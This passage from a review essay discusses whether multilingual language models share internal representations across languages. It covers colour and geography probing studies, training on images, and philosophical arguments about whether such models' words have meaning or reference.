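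Cases where word use varies independently of the world could provide evidence for one reading over the other. Søgaard and colleagues varied word use by training word vectors on parliamentary debates, Wikipedia or medical text. Without a starting dictionary, matching English and Spanish worked when both texts came from the same domain and almost always failed when they didn't. The world was the same in both cases, so this favours the similar-use reading, but only weakly, because matching also fails when only the training algorithm differs, and starting from identically spelled words often gave decent results across domains. A better test would be to train one of Zhou and colleagues' models on medical text and another on parliamentary debates, then measure how much of the alignment remains on ordinary sentences.

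One could also compare words for real and imaginary things. If "dragon" and "unicorn" align across languages as well as equally common words for real animals do, alignment doesn't depend on the things existing. Alignment alone then couldn't establish a connection between "horse" and horses, though the word's alignment could still have something to do with them.

Researchers would have more control in an artificial world. They could simulate a set of objects, generate descriptions of them in two invented languages, and train a separate model on each language. If both groups of simulated speakers made the same mistake, such as always calling the red blocks heavy, a model trained only on their descriptions could not detect it. Unrelated mistakes, however, might cancel out. The structure the two models share could then match the simulated world more closely than a typical description does, which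 would support the common-world reading.

Comparing language models with vision models gives evidence that depends less on how people use words. The overlap that remains after the 2026 criticisms suggests that text contains information about at least the broad categories of visible things. But people choose which pictures to take and put on Wikipedia, so this comparison still depends partly on human interests. Physical measurements, such as those of colours or the positions of cities, are a more direct standard.

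## Does the shared structure match the world outside text?

A model's representations of two languages can share a structure that doesn't match the world. A stricter test compares that structure with a domain that people have measured without relying on words, such as colour or geography. Researchers collect the model's hidden states for the names of colours or cities in each language and check whether the distances between the states match the measured distances.

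For colour, researchers mostly use CIE-LAB, which describes each colour by its lightness and its positions between green and red and between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours roughly corresponds to how different they look, and a distance of 2.3 is just noticeable under controlled conditions. CIE-LAB therefore reflects human vision rather than the physical properties of light, but it doesn't depend on colour names.

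### Colour descriptions in ten languages

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) applied this test to five text-only models and to PaliGemma2, which also takes images as input. It used three datasets. MLMC has 8,521 colour descriptions in ten languages, mostly plain ones such as "dark green". M-ColorNames has 21,364 descriptions in six languages, taken from a website where users invent names such as "garden's darkest night". The third dataset has 122 chips from the Munsell system, a standard set of colour samples.

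At each layer, they averaged the states of a description's tokens. They then used a version of CKA to compare the arrangement of these states with the arrangement of the colours in CIE-LAB, and to compare the arrangements of the same colours in different languages. The match with CIE-LAB mostly lay between 0.0 and 0.2, and the agreement between languages between 0.15 and 0.7. In this table, the CIE-LAB scores are for up to 1,000 English descriptions from MLMC:

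| Model | CIE-LAB, best layer | CIE-LAB, last layer | Between languages, layer 0 | Between languages, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | – | – | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The text-only models matched CIE-LAB best at layer 0 or 1. Layer 0 holds the tokens' initial vectors, before attention combines them, so later processing mostly weakened the match. The early agreement between languages may partly come from shared tokens. For instance, one Portuguese description in MLMC is "navy".

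Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models share a geometry of colour language, not of colour perception. The data fit that conclusion, but the difference between 0.2 and 0.7 may exaggerate the contrast, because the chance level of CKA depends on what is being compared. Shuffled colours scored close to zero against CIE-LAB, which has only three dimensions, but two unrelated sets of high-dimensional states can have a high CKA. Judging the agreement between languages would therefore require a shuffled baseline for each pair of languages. Some of the comparisons must also use few colours, since MLMC has only 159 distinct colours for Portuguese.

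The match with CIE-LAB also depends heavily on the wording. English descriptions with a basic colour term such as "red" or "green" scored 0.31 to 0.41 at the best layer, while descriptions without one, such as "dull teal", scored 0.07 to 0.10. Some low scores are weak evidence about the models. One French name in M-ColorNames is "petite amie" ("girlfriend"), and people couldn't work out the colour from that either.

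### How a probe can succeed where the geometry fails

Despite the weak match, a linear probe at layer 6 of Mistral-7B sorted MLMC colours into warm and cool with 96.7% accuracy, where guessing would achieve 50%. The probe needs only one useful direction, whereas CKA takes account of every direction along which the states vary. Suppose each state had two numbers, one for warmth and a larger one for the length of the name:

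| English | Spanish | State in both languages |
|---|---|---|
| red | rojo | (1, −3) |
| orange | naranja | (1, 3) |
| blue | azul | (−1, −3) |
| green | verde | (−1, 3) |

A probe that reads the first number classifies all four colours correctly, but "red" is 2 away from "blue" and 6 away from "orange". If perception distinguished only warm from cool, the linear CKA between the model's states and perception would be just 0.11. The linear CKA between English and Spanish would be 1, because their states are identical. So a model can have a nearly perfect probe score and complete agreement between languages even if its geometry fits perception poorly.

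The accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that learns from "light green" that "green" is cool can also classify "dark green", as could a short word list. Loyola and colleagues state that the probes did best where the match with CIE-LAB peaked, but Mistral's match peaked at layer 0, not layer 6. Across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, they found a correlation of 0.70 between the match and the probe's accuracy on M-ColorNames, but the average strength of 120 such correlations was 0.38, and only 12.5% were statistically significant.

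### An earlier and more positive result

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, concluded that text-only models do learn some of the structure of perceived colour. They tested three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, only in English. Their colour data came from 51 people who had each named 330 colour chips. The researchers gave each colour word the average CIE-LAB position of the chips people had given that name. For the 18 most common words, they then averaged the models' states for each word across many sentences, such as "the skirt is red".

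The first test compared the similarities between words with the similarities between colours, without training anything. When the words appeared in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.23 to 0.26. This is significantly above zero but weak, and fastText's fixed word vectors also reached 0.23.

A linear map trained to predict CIE-LAB coordinates from the models' states reached a selectivity of 0.78 for ELECTRA and 0.76 for BERT. Selectivity is the share of variation the map explained beyond a control with shuffled colours. But fastText and simple co-occurrence counts reached 0.70 to 0.72.

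These scores may all be so high because of how the researchers represented the chips. For each chip, they averaged the states of the names people had given it, weighted by how many people used each name. If 30 people called a chip "blue" and 21 called it "purple", its state lay between the states for those two words. These proportions already contain a lot of information about the colour, and a linear map could use it even if the 18 words had random vectors. The control that shuffles the colours can't detect this problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between the proportions and the colour. A control that used random vectors for the words could detect it.

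The two colour studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the untrained comparison gave a weak match and a trained probe did well. Abdou and colleagues also had easier material. They used common words and averaged over many sentences and chips, which reduces noise. Loyola and colleagues used thousands of free descriptions, each of a single colour and without a surrounding sentence. Their higher scores for basic colour terms fit this explanation.

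Abdou and colleagues also found that the match was weaker for color words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", where the word has little to do with how anything looks. This is a clue to where the match comes from.

### Languages divide colours differently

CIE-LAB is the same for speakers of every language, but colour vocabularies differ. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue ("siniy") and light blue ("goluboy"), and Korean has native, Chinese-derived and borrowed words for red. However, *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) cites Lindsey and Brown's finding that colour naming follows a limited set of recurring patterns across languages. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes a theory by Zaslavsky and colleagues that colour vocabularies balance being informative to listeners with being simple.

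Ideally, a model's English and Russian states would have the same overall arrangement of colours, with an extra boundary within the Russian blues. If the two sets of states agreed perfectly, the model would have missed that boundary.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested whether models reproduce such boundaries in their answers. They gave three GPT models the codes of 330 colours and had them choose from 15 colour names, in English or in Russian. For comparison, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers named the colours themselves. This table shows for how many colours each Russian name was the most common choice:

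| Russian name | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| siniy (blue) | 29 | 18 |
| goluboy (light blue) | 26 | 33 |
| fioletovyy (violet) | 32 | 27 |
| lilovyy (lilac) | 18 | 20 |

GPT-4 reproduced the Russian colour categories, though not their exact boundaries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.59 with English speakers and 0.54 with Russian speakers. The English speakers scored 0.73 to 0.75 with people in an earlier laboratory study. In English, GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its main choice for 46 colours but people's main choice for only 15.

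These answers show that a model can learn each language's colour boundaries, but they reveal little about the model's hidden states. The colour codes also made the task easier. A code such as #FF0000 gives the amounts of red, green and blue light, so the model received a measurement as text. Web pages also often list such codes next to colour names.

Some differences between a model's languages don't reflect differences between the people who speak them. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that take images as input share a smaller colour vocabulary in less dominant languages. This is probably because of how the models were trained, rather than because speakers of those languages distinguish fewer colours.

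### Places and dates

Geography offers a standard that doesn't depend on human vision. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal state at the last token of the name. For places they weren't trained on, the probes explained 88% of the variation with the smallest model (R² = 0.88) and 91% with the largest. R² was 0.79 to 0.84 for the years historical figures died, but only 0.22 to 0.36 for the locations of places within New York City.

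Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that such a probe could succeed even if the model had no map. If the model had a separate direction for each country, the probe could learn to predict a latitude of 46 degrees for anything in France and 40 for anything in Spain. The coordinates would come from the probe's training data, and the model would supply only each place's country. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the training data. For each place in that country, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. This error rose from about 7% to 16% or 17%, where chance is 50%. The probes often got the direction of the missing country right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, since a model with directions for larger regions could also produce this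 result.

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) extended the test to much smaller models. Even tiny ones gave a recognisable map, and accuracy rose steadily with size. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal between countries. Errors were smaller for places in countries mentioned more often in the training text, while a place's population made no difference. The maps therefore partly reflect what people write about.

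Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, needed hardly any training data. They took the vectors $p$ and $q$ that an embedding model gives to two places at opposite extremes, such as the far north and the far south, and scored any other place $c$ by

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(c,\; p-q)$$

With two such pairs for each axis, the scores correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with true longitude at 0.94. With so few examples, the method can hardly memorise each country's position. Some places still ended up far from their true location. One was the Statue of Liberty, perhaps because its name consists of common words or because it has many replicas.

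The same method put American presidents' speeches and daily news roughly in chronological order. It worked for dates between the examples that defined the axis but not for earlier or later ones. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis follows the changing topics of a period rather than time in general.

None of these studies tested the same probe in several languages. Godey and colleagues included two multilingual models, XLM-R and mGPT, but prompted them only in English. Both did somewhat worse than comparable models. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tests reasoning about described scenes in eight languages, but scores the models' answers, not their hidden states. A direct test would train a probe on English place names and apply it to Chinese or Arabic names for places in countries left out of the training data. If the probe put those places roughly where they belong,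 the model would have a roughly accurate map shared by the two languages.

### Could word counts draw the same map?

Places in the same region tend to appear in text with the same languages, foods and politicians, so word co-occurrence alone might be enough to locate them on a map. In 2021, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* found that the fixed word vectors of Word2Vec predicted the coordinates of cities about as well as BERT or GPT-2. The predictions from all of them were off by thousands of kilometres on average.

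In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test with fixed vectors from GloVe and Wikipedia2Vec. With GloVe, a name's vector is the average of the vectors of its words. Wikipedia2Vec has a separate vector for each place or person, based on the words around links to the corresponding Wikipedia article.

| Representation | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Median error (km) | Year of death (R²) |
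|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, by place or person | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

GloVe's vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and its vectors for western places were closer to the names of American universities. These associations help a probe predict a place's coordinates, though they are not coordinates themselves.

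A high R² is also weak evidence of a map. Predicting the average position of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the Llama-2 probes. Within countries, the Llama-2-7B probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, every representation did worse than always guessing the average position. This is a harder test than leaving out one country, whose neighbours remain in the training data.

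Word co-occurrence can be used to map even fictional places. Godey and colleagues cite a study in which Louwerse and Benesh predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from how often the place names occurred together in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Word co-occurrence may explain how a language model learned its map, but the model still has one, and Barenholtz says explicitly that the results don't rule out internal models of the world. The same argument applies to GloVe, though, whose vectors also contain a rough map. So anyone who takes a successful map probe as evidence of more than word associations has to show what the language model adds beyond GloVe. Llama-2's smaller errors suggest that it adds something, but it may only be making better use of the same associations.

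Barenholtz proposes testing items whose location differs from what their names suggest. For example, a text could introduce an invented village called New Oslo in the mountains of Peru, and researchers could check whether a probe trained on real places puts it in South America. Another option is to intervene on the model, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with individual neurons that they found track place or time. This tests whether the model uses those neurons, which a comparison with fixed vectors can't do.

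If the structure that languages share also matches real-world measurements, the languages don't merely share a mistake. But that match can't show that the model has any source of information besides text, because people usually describe real places accurately, and a model can learn from those descriptions.

### Training on images and sound

Models that also learn from images have a source besides text, but so far it seems to have changed their representation of text surprisingly little. PaliGemma2 is an image-trained model built on Gemma-2-2B. Its agreement between languages was similar to Gemma's in the first and last layers and somewhat higher halfway through, at 0.54 compared with 0.44. Loyola and colleagues leave open whether images improve the match with perception. In preliminary tests of two early vision-language models, Abdou and colleagues saw no major difference from text-only ones.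 GPT-4, which was also trained on images, came closer than earlier GPT models to people's ratings of how similar two colours are. But Marjieh and colleagues found equally large gains for pitch and taste, which suggests that images weren't the reason.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, made the comparison more directly, with Qwen and Mistral models before and after training on images. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order. The image-trained models were good at counting the shapes in the drawing, but when they saw only the program, they did no better than the text-only versions. Probes also found no more information about the shapes in the image-trained models' hidden states than in those of the text-only versions, and the image-trained models' states were no easier to match with the states of a separate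 vision model. The matching result also held for ordinary photo captions.

Singh and colleagues then trained a model to predict, from the program alone, the states it would have had if it had seen the drawing. This improved its counting on the text version, although the training included no counting. So the usual training on images leaves useful information unused when the model reads text.

Training on images connects words with pictures. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes adjusting an image until its representation in a vision-language model matched that of a word such as "Jupiter". For many concepts, the resulting image was recognisable even when the representations came from the first layer. A test that measures only the arrangement of words would miss this connection. Theories of reference differ on whether words need such a connection to refer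 or whether a structural match is enough.

Learning from images doesn't guarantee human-like colour categories either. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, tested eleven image encoders on 330 colours, shown as shaded spheres. They compared the results with human categories drawn from a survey of 2,496 people, in which a colour could belong partly to several categories. The rank correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. The two highest came from models that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, while models that learn to match images with text reached only 0.44 to 0.56. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect a perfect match from a model trained only on text.

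There is less evidence about sound. Marjieh and colleagues had GPT models rate how similar two sounds are from written descriptions. The correlation with people's judgments was 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for loudness, but only 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. But GPT-4's explanations of its ratings referred to octaves and frequency ratios, so it may have applied music theory from its training text. To find out what hearing adds, researchers could train a copy of a text-only model on recordings and check whether words such as "whisper", "murmur" and "shout" then correspond more closely to measured loudness in each language.

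## Would shared and causally used representations count as understanding?

Suppose experiments showed that a model has a single state for "lungs" and "pulmones", that it uses that state when answering in either language, and that the state fits human anatomy. People who accepted this could still disagree about whether the model understands either word, because they disagree about what meaning is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

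In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the published views into five positions. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how words and sentences relate to one another, from referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to things in the world.

| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no | no |
| Inference only | yes | no |
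| Structural match | yes | yes, because the model's states mirror the world's structure |
| Communicative chains | yes | yes, because the words come from people who used them to refer |
| Feedback | yes | only in chatbots, through training on people's judgments |

Søgaard defends a sixth view, that structure and communicative chains both contribute to reference. Colour words might refer mainly because of their place in a structure, and proper names mainly because of who used them before.

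### Are more languages more than form?

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known case for the syntax-only position in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that people can use $e$ to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. Intents are about something outside language, which can be as abstract as a bank account or an imaginary world. A system that receives only expressions therefore has no data from which to learn the pairs.

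Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, and then cuts the cable and takes B's place. It can keep up small talk. But when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only send back something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the question about the bear, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

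This hasn't held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Because newer models often give plausible answers to such questions, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a version in which the castaways may never notice the switch. The definition still excludes that octopus, since it has no access to anyone's intents. But Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail because people keep producing new intents, so it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Models answer plenty of new questions without having memorised the answers, so text evidently contains more usable structure than Bender and Koller assumed.

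A second language would not change Bender and Koller's conclusion. If their octopus also listened to a cable between two Spanish speakers, it might work out from the patterns alone that "coco" behaves in Spanish as "coconut" does in English, and start to translate. It still wouldn't recognise a coconut. Bender and Koller say that the amount of form is irrelevant, but they hesitate over translation. Some models learn to translate without parallel sentences, and they concede that if such models became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They answer that accurate translation wouldn't require understanding. No similarity between languages could then be evidence against their view, which suggests that the dispute here is more about the word "meaning" than about what models do.

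Bender and Koller's argument is also limited to models trained only to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with images, or from labels that mark when one sentence follows logically from another. So the argument applies to the single-language Goldfish models, but not straightforwardly to a chat model that has also learned from images and human feedback.

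### Learning which expressions are equal

Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub couldn't learn what the programs do, but they also concede that some of this code consists of unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return. Merrill and colleagues developed a theorem from this concession in 2021. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) explains and tests the theorem.

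In this theory, a learner may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It has learned the language if it can then represent each expression in such a way that a second procedure can compare any two without asking further questions. With $\mu(e)$ for the representation of expression $e$, $\delta$ for the second procedure and $\kappa$ for the context, the condition is

$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa)$$

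where the double brackets stand for an expression's value. In an experiment, a pretrained model supplies $\mu$ and a probe supplies $\delta$. Merrill and colleagues proved that this is always possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. They also constructed a language that isn't transparent and for which it is impossible.

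Wu and colleagues trained models on formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". The models saw only equations between formulas, such as (T∧F)=(F∨F), and never a formula equated with T or F alone. In an altered version of the language, some expressions changed their value depending on what surrounded them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in every test:

| Test | Language | Generative model (%) | Encoder (%) |
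|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe: are two formulas equal? | Transparent | 98.8 | 50.1 |
| | Context-dependent | 79.9 | 49.5 |
| Model's own prediction: is a formula true? | Transparent | 97.0 | 95.4 |
| | Context-dependent | 91.1 | 50.4 |

The generative model scored 91.1%, but its results varied a lot depending on how it was asked. Still, models can learn a good deal about values from equations alone, though learning is harder when values depend on context. The encoder's results for the transparent language also show that a simple probe can miss information a model has. The encoder predicted truth values well, so it must have had the information, but the probe found none of it.

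For every equation $a=b$ in the training data, Wu and colleagues also included $b=a$, $a=a$ and $b=b$. Without $a=a$ and $b=b$, the probe's accuracy on the generative model fell to chance. The models needed evidence of how "=" behaves before they could learn from it, and ordinary text doesn't contain such carefully balanced evidence.

Natural languages aren't transparent either. "Ana believes that the morning star is a planet" can be true while "Ana believes that the evening star is a planet" is false, although both names refer to Venus. Philosophers call this referential opacity. Wu and colleagues proved that it violates strong transparency, and their probes and similarity tests found little sign that the largest GPT-2 and BERT models represent it. Those models are old, so the finding is weak evidence about current ones. The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to English, but that doesn't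 prove English can't be learned from text.

Translations would add more equations of the same kind. A theorem about learning equality is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find shared representations, but a learner given "pulmones = lungs" learns only that the two expressions have the same value, not what that value is.

### Meaning as a word's role

Some philosophers think equality and inference are most of what there is to learn. Wu and colleagues adopt this view for their experiments, counting a model as understanding a language if it can work out how expressions relate to one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a defence of the view by Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People have concepts of justice, prime numbers and quarks without perceiving them directly, and text contains many of the relations that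 give these concepts their content.

Multilingual evidence is most valuable on this view. If "despertar" has the same role in Spanish as "wake" has in English, the two words mean the same, and nobody has to show anything further about sleeping people. To make this precise, let $e \vdash f$ mean that a model infers sentence $f$ from sentence $e$, and let $t$ translate English into Spanish. The model gives English and Spanish sentences the same roles if

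$$e \vdash f \iff t(e) \vdash t(f)$$

for every pair of sentences. From "The nurse woke the doctor" it should infer that the doctor had been asleep, and not that the nurse had, and it should do the same in Spanish.

Similar hidden states are only indirect evidence that words share a role across languages, because a role consists in what the model does with a state. Interventions are more relevant because they can test this directly. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped "antonym" for "synonym" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the change had the right effect in English, French and Chinese, which is direct evidence that these words share one small part of their roles.

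Evidence against sameness of meaning is just as direct. A model that gives Ottawa as the capital of Canada in English and Toronto in Chinese draws different conclusions from the same question. But when Llama-2 answered Toronto in Chinese, "Ottawa" was its leading candidate in the middle layers. Whether the meanings differ in this case depends on whether an inferential role includes everything up to the final output or only the earlier processing, and the inferential view doesn't settle that.

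Requiring exactly the same inferences would also be too strict. In Russian, something "siniy" (dark blue) isn't "goluboy" (light blue), while English "blue" covers both. If every inference counted, hardly any word would have an exact translation, and two English speakers would seldom mean the same thing by a word. Inferentialists therefore need degrees of similarity, and it is unclear how much similarity is enough.

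Søgaard suspects that the syntax-only camp doesn't really deny that models learn inferential meaning, that is, how concepts relate to each other. He thinks models must have learned these relations because they generalise to new text and are too small to memorise most of their training data. The more serious disagreement is about whether the relations connect to anything outside the text.

### Swapping cats and cherries

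In the logic language, perfect knowledge of relations can leave reference undetermined. Suppose someone reads T as "false", F as "true", ∧ as "or" and ∨ as "and". Every formula then has the opposite value, but any two formulas that had the same value still do, so each of the 819 million training sequences is equally correct under either reading. The sequences therefore don't determine whether T stands for truth or falsehood.

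The philosopher Hilary Putnam generalised this idea in three works between 1977 and 1981. Take a world that contains only a cat, which is asleep, and a cherry, which is shining. Now swap what the words refer to:

| English | Spanish | Ordinary reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | el gato | the cat | the cherry |
| the cherry | la cereza | the cherry | the cat |
| sleeps | duerme | whatever sleeps (the cat) | the cherry |
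| shines | brilla | whatever shines (the cherry) | the cat |

"The cat sleeps" is true on the ordinary reading because the cat is among the things that sleep. On the swapped reading, "the cat" refers to the cherry and "sleeps" applies to the cherry, so the sentence is still true. "The cat shines" is false on both readings. In general, if $\pi$ is any rearrangement of the objects, $a$ an object and $P$ the set of things a word applies to, then

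$$a \in P \iff \pi(a) \in \pi(P)$$

so no sentence changes its truth value. Putnam showed how to extend the trick to other possible situations, so that sentences also keep the conditions under which they would be true.

"Gato" and "cat" still refer to the same thing as each other after the swap. Since the text is unchanged, so is any model trained on it. Its states for the two languages would be just as similar, a probe trained on English would transfer to Spanish just as well, and patching the state for "gato" into an English sentence would have the same effect. Adding a hundred more languages wouldn't reveal the swap, as long as it is the same in all of them.

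PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* notes that Putnam didn't believe reference is so indeterminate. He used the absurd result against metaphysical realism, which roughly holds that the world has a fixed structure independent of how we think about it. Everyone agrees that "cat" doesn't refer to cherries, so the question is what rules this out and whether it applies to language models. In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis replied that some groups are better candidates for reference than others because their members belong together by nature. Cats are such a group, but "cherries in some situations and cats in others" is not. If that is right, naturalness helps determine reference for models as much as for people.

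A match with measurements also rules out some swaps in what words refer to. If "red" referred to blue things and "blue" to red ones, a model that represents "red" as close to "orange" would fit human colour vision worse. This assumes that closeness between states stands for looking similar, and a sceptic can reinterpret closeness too. Søgaard answers that the measure of distance in these models is fixed and that their structure consists of relations people can interpret, so a match isn't trivial. That seems a good reply to the claim that researchers could find a map of the world in any set of vectors. It is weaker against Putnam, because the people who interpret the relations decide what closeness stands for.

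Søgaard also argues for reference directly from multilingual evidence. He says that extracting a bilingual dictionary from separately trained vectors, without any translations, would be impossible if models had learned only inferential relations. Since it is possible, he concludes that they must have learned more. Bender and Koller consider much the same kind of evidence and draw the opposite conclusion.

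Søgaard's first premise is the weak point. Extracting a dictionary requires only that the distances among words in one language match those in the other, and these distances are relations among words. In the swapped world, the procedure would still pair "gato" with "cat". Models whose states align with image representations or brain recordings give him better evidence, because one side of the comparison isn't language. Even there, he claims only weak referential semantics, meaning reference to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

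### Words with a history

A natural reply to Putnam is that cats, not cherries, led people to write "cat". Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, drawing on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In one of their examples, Luke's only information about Peano is a false sentence he read, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". When Luke repeats it, he still refers to Peano, because his use of the name traces back to the man. A model also gets its words from people who used them to refer.

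This reply applies to every model trained on human text, from multilingual BERT to the latest chat systems, which makes the findings about shared representations almost irrelevant. "Peano" would refer to Peano in a model's Spanish and English output even if the model processed the two languages separately. Søgaard objects that the account is too permissive as a theory of understanding, because a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal history as a good one.

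Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that causal history doesn't even fix reference. "Water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, but oxygen was involved in the word's history whenever H₂O was, so something else must determine which one the word refers to. Saul Kripke, whose work underlies much of this tradition, thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that Putnam required certain intentions, and warns that an indirect causal link through training data doesn't guarantee grounding. Koch, however, holds that a causal theory lets models use names and kind terms with their usual reference, and has defended this view against a 2025 objection by Green.

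*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further than Ostertag. It argues that most expressions have several possible interpretations, and that only the speaker's intentions and other attitudes can determine which one applies. It concludes that language models' words mean nothing, because the models lack such attitudes.

In Körner and colleagues' patching experiment with the French word "avocat", a state inside the model selected "attorney" over "avocado". Selecting a word's sense is one of the things intentions are supposed to do. But English already distinguishes these two senses, so the state doesn't explain how either English word comes to refer.

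### States with a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to history, but they include the model's training as well as the history of its words. They distinguish referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, from other things people call grounding, such as links from words to other words or to sensory representations. In their published paper, referential grounding requires that an internal state stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and that a process of selection have given the state the function of carrying that information.

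The theory comes from biology. A frog's brain contains cells that respond to flies. Frogs whose cells responded to shadows went hungry, so evolution favoured cells that carried information about flies. That history gives the cells the function of detecting flies, which they can perform badly. When such a cell fires at a plastic pellet, it misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a language model meets the causal condition through its training text, because the world influences what people write. Their clearest case of selection is training on human preferences. If raters choose the more accurate of two answers, and developers adjust the model to make such answers more probable, states that help to produce true answers survive because of how things are in the world. The model needn't always be right, because a state can have a function and still fail to fulfil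 it.

Shared representations could matter a lot here. The raters might all have judged answers in English. If the model uses the same state for "lungs" and "pulmones", the feedback selected that state for tracking lungs, and this history applies to the Spanish word too. If the model uses a separate state for "pulmones", that state has no such history. For this transfer, the model would have to process "pulmones" using the state that the feedback shaped, not just a similar one, so interventions such as patching are better evidence than high cosine similarity.

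More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so tracking the situation is more efficient for a model than memorising descriptions. Each new language adds descriptions without adding situations, which should strengthen the pressure to track situations, so we would expect the model to develop states shared between languages. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found states in the network that encode whose piece is on each square, and when they changed one of these states, the network's predictions of legal moves changed accordingly.

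But Othello transcripts follow the rules of the game, while people often write things that are false. If English and Spanish writers repeated the same myth, a model would predict text in both languages better by tracking the myth than by tracking the facts.

Raters may not solve this problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that feedback only lets a model borrow the raters' connection to the world. A model gets its reward if it convinces a mistaken rater, whereas a frog that misses the fly doesn't eat. This objection doesn't seem decisive, since a rater who looks things up lets the facts affect which answers are rewarded. But where raters share a false belief, training will favour states that track that belief. Cojocariu also makes the stronger claim that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language.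 He thinks grounding begins with an organism's own encounters with things, as when a child knows cats before learning the word.

Søgaard objects to the role of feedback for a different reason. Suppose a model is already so good that training on feedback leaves its parameters unchanged. On the feedback view, only the later of two identical versions refers to anything, which he finds absurd. A defender could reply that a perfectly forged banknote isn't money either, because of where it came from. The objection also has less force against Coelho Mollo and Millière than Søgaard's classification suggests, since they allow that the earlier version might already have some grounded states. But if training history matters at all, probing hidden states isn't enough to determine whether a model refers to anything, because identical models give identical probe results. One would also have to know how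 their developers trained them.

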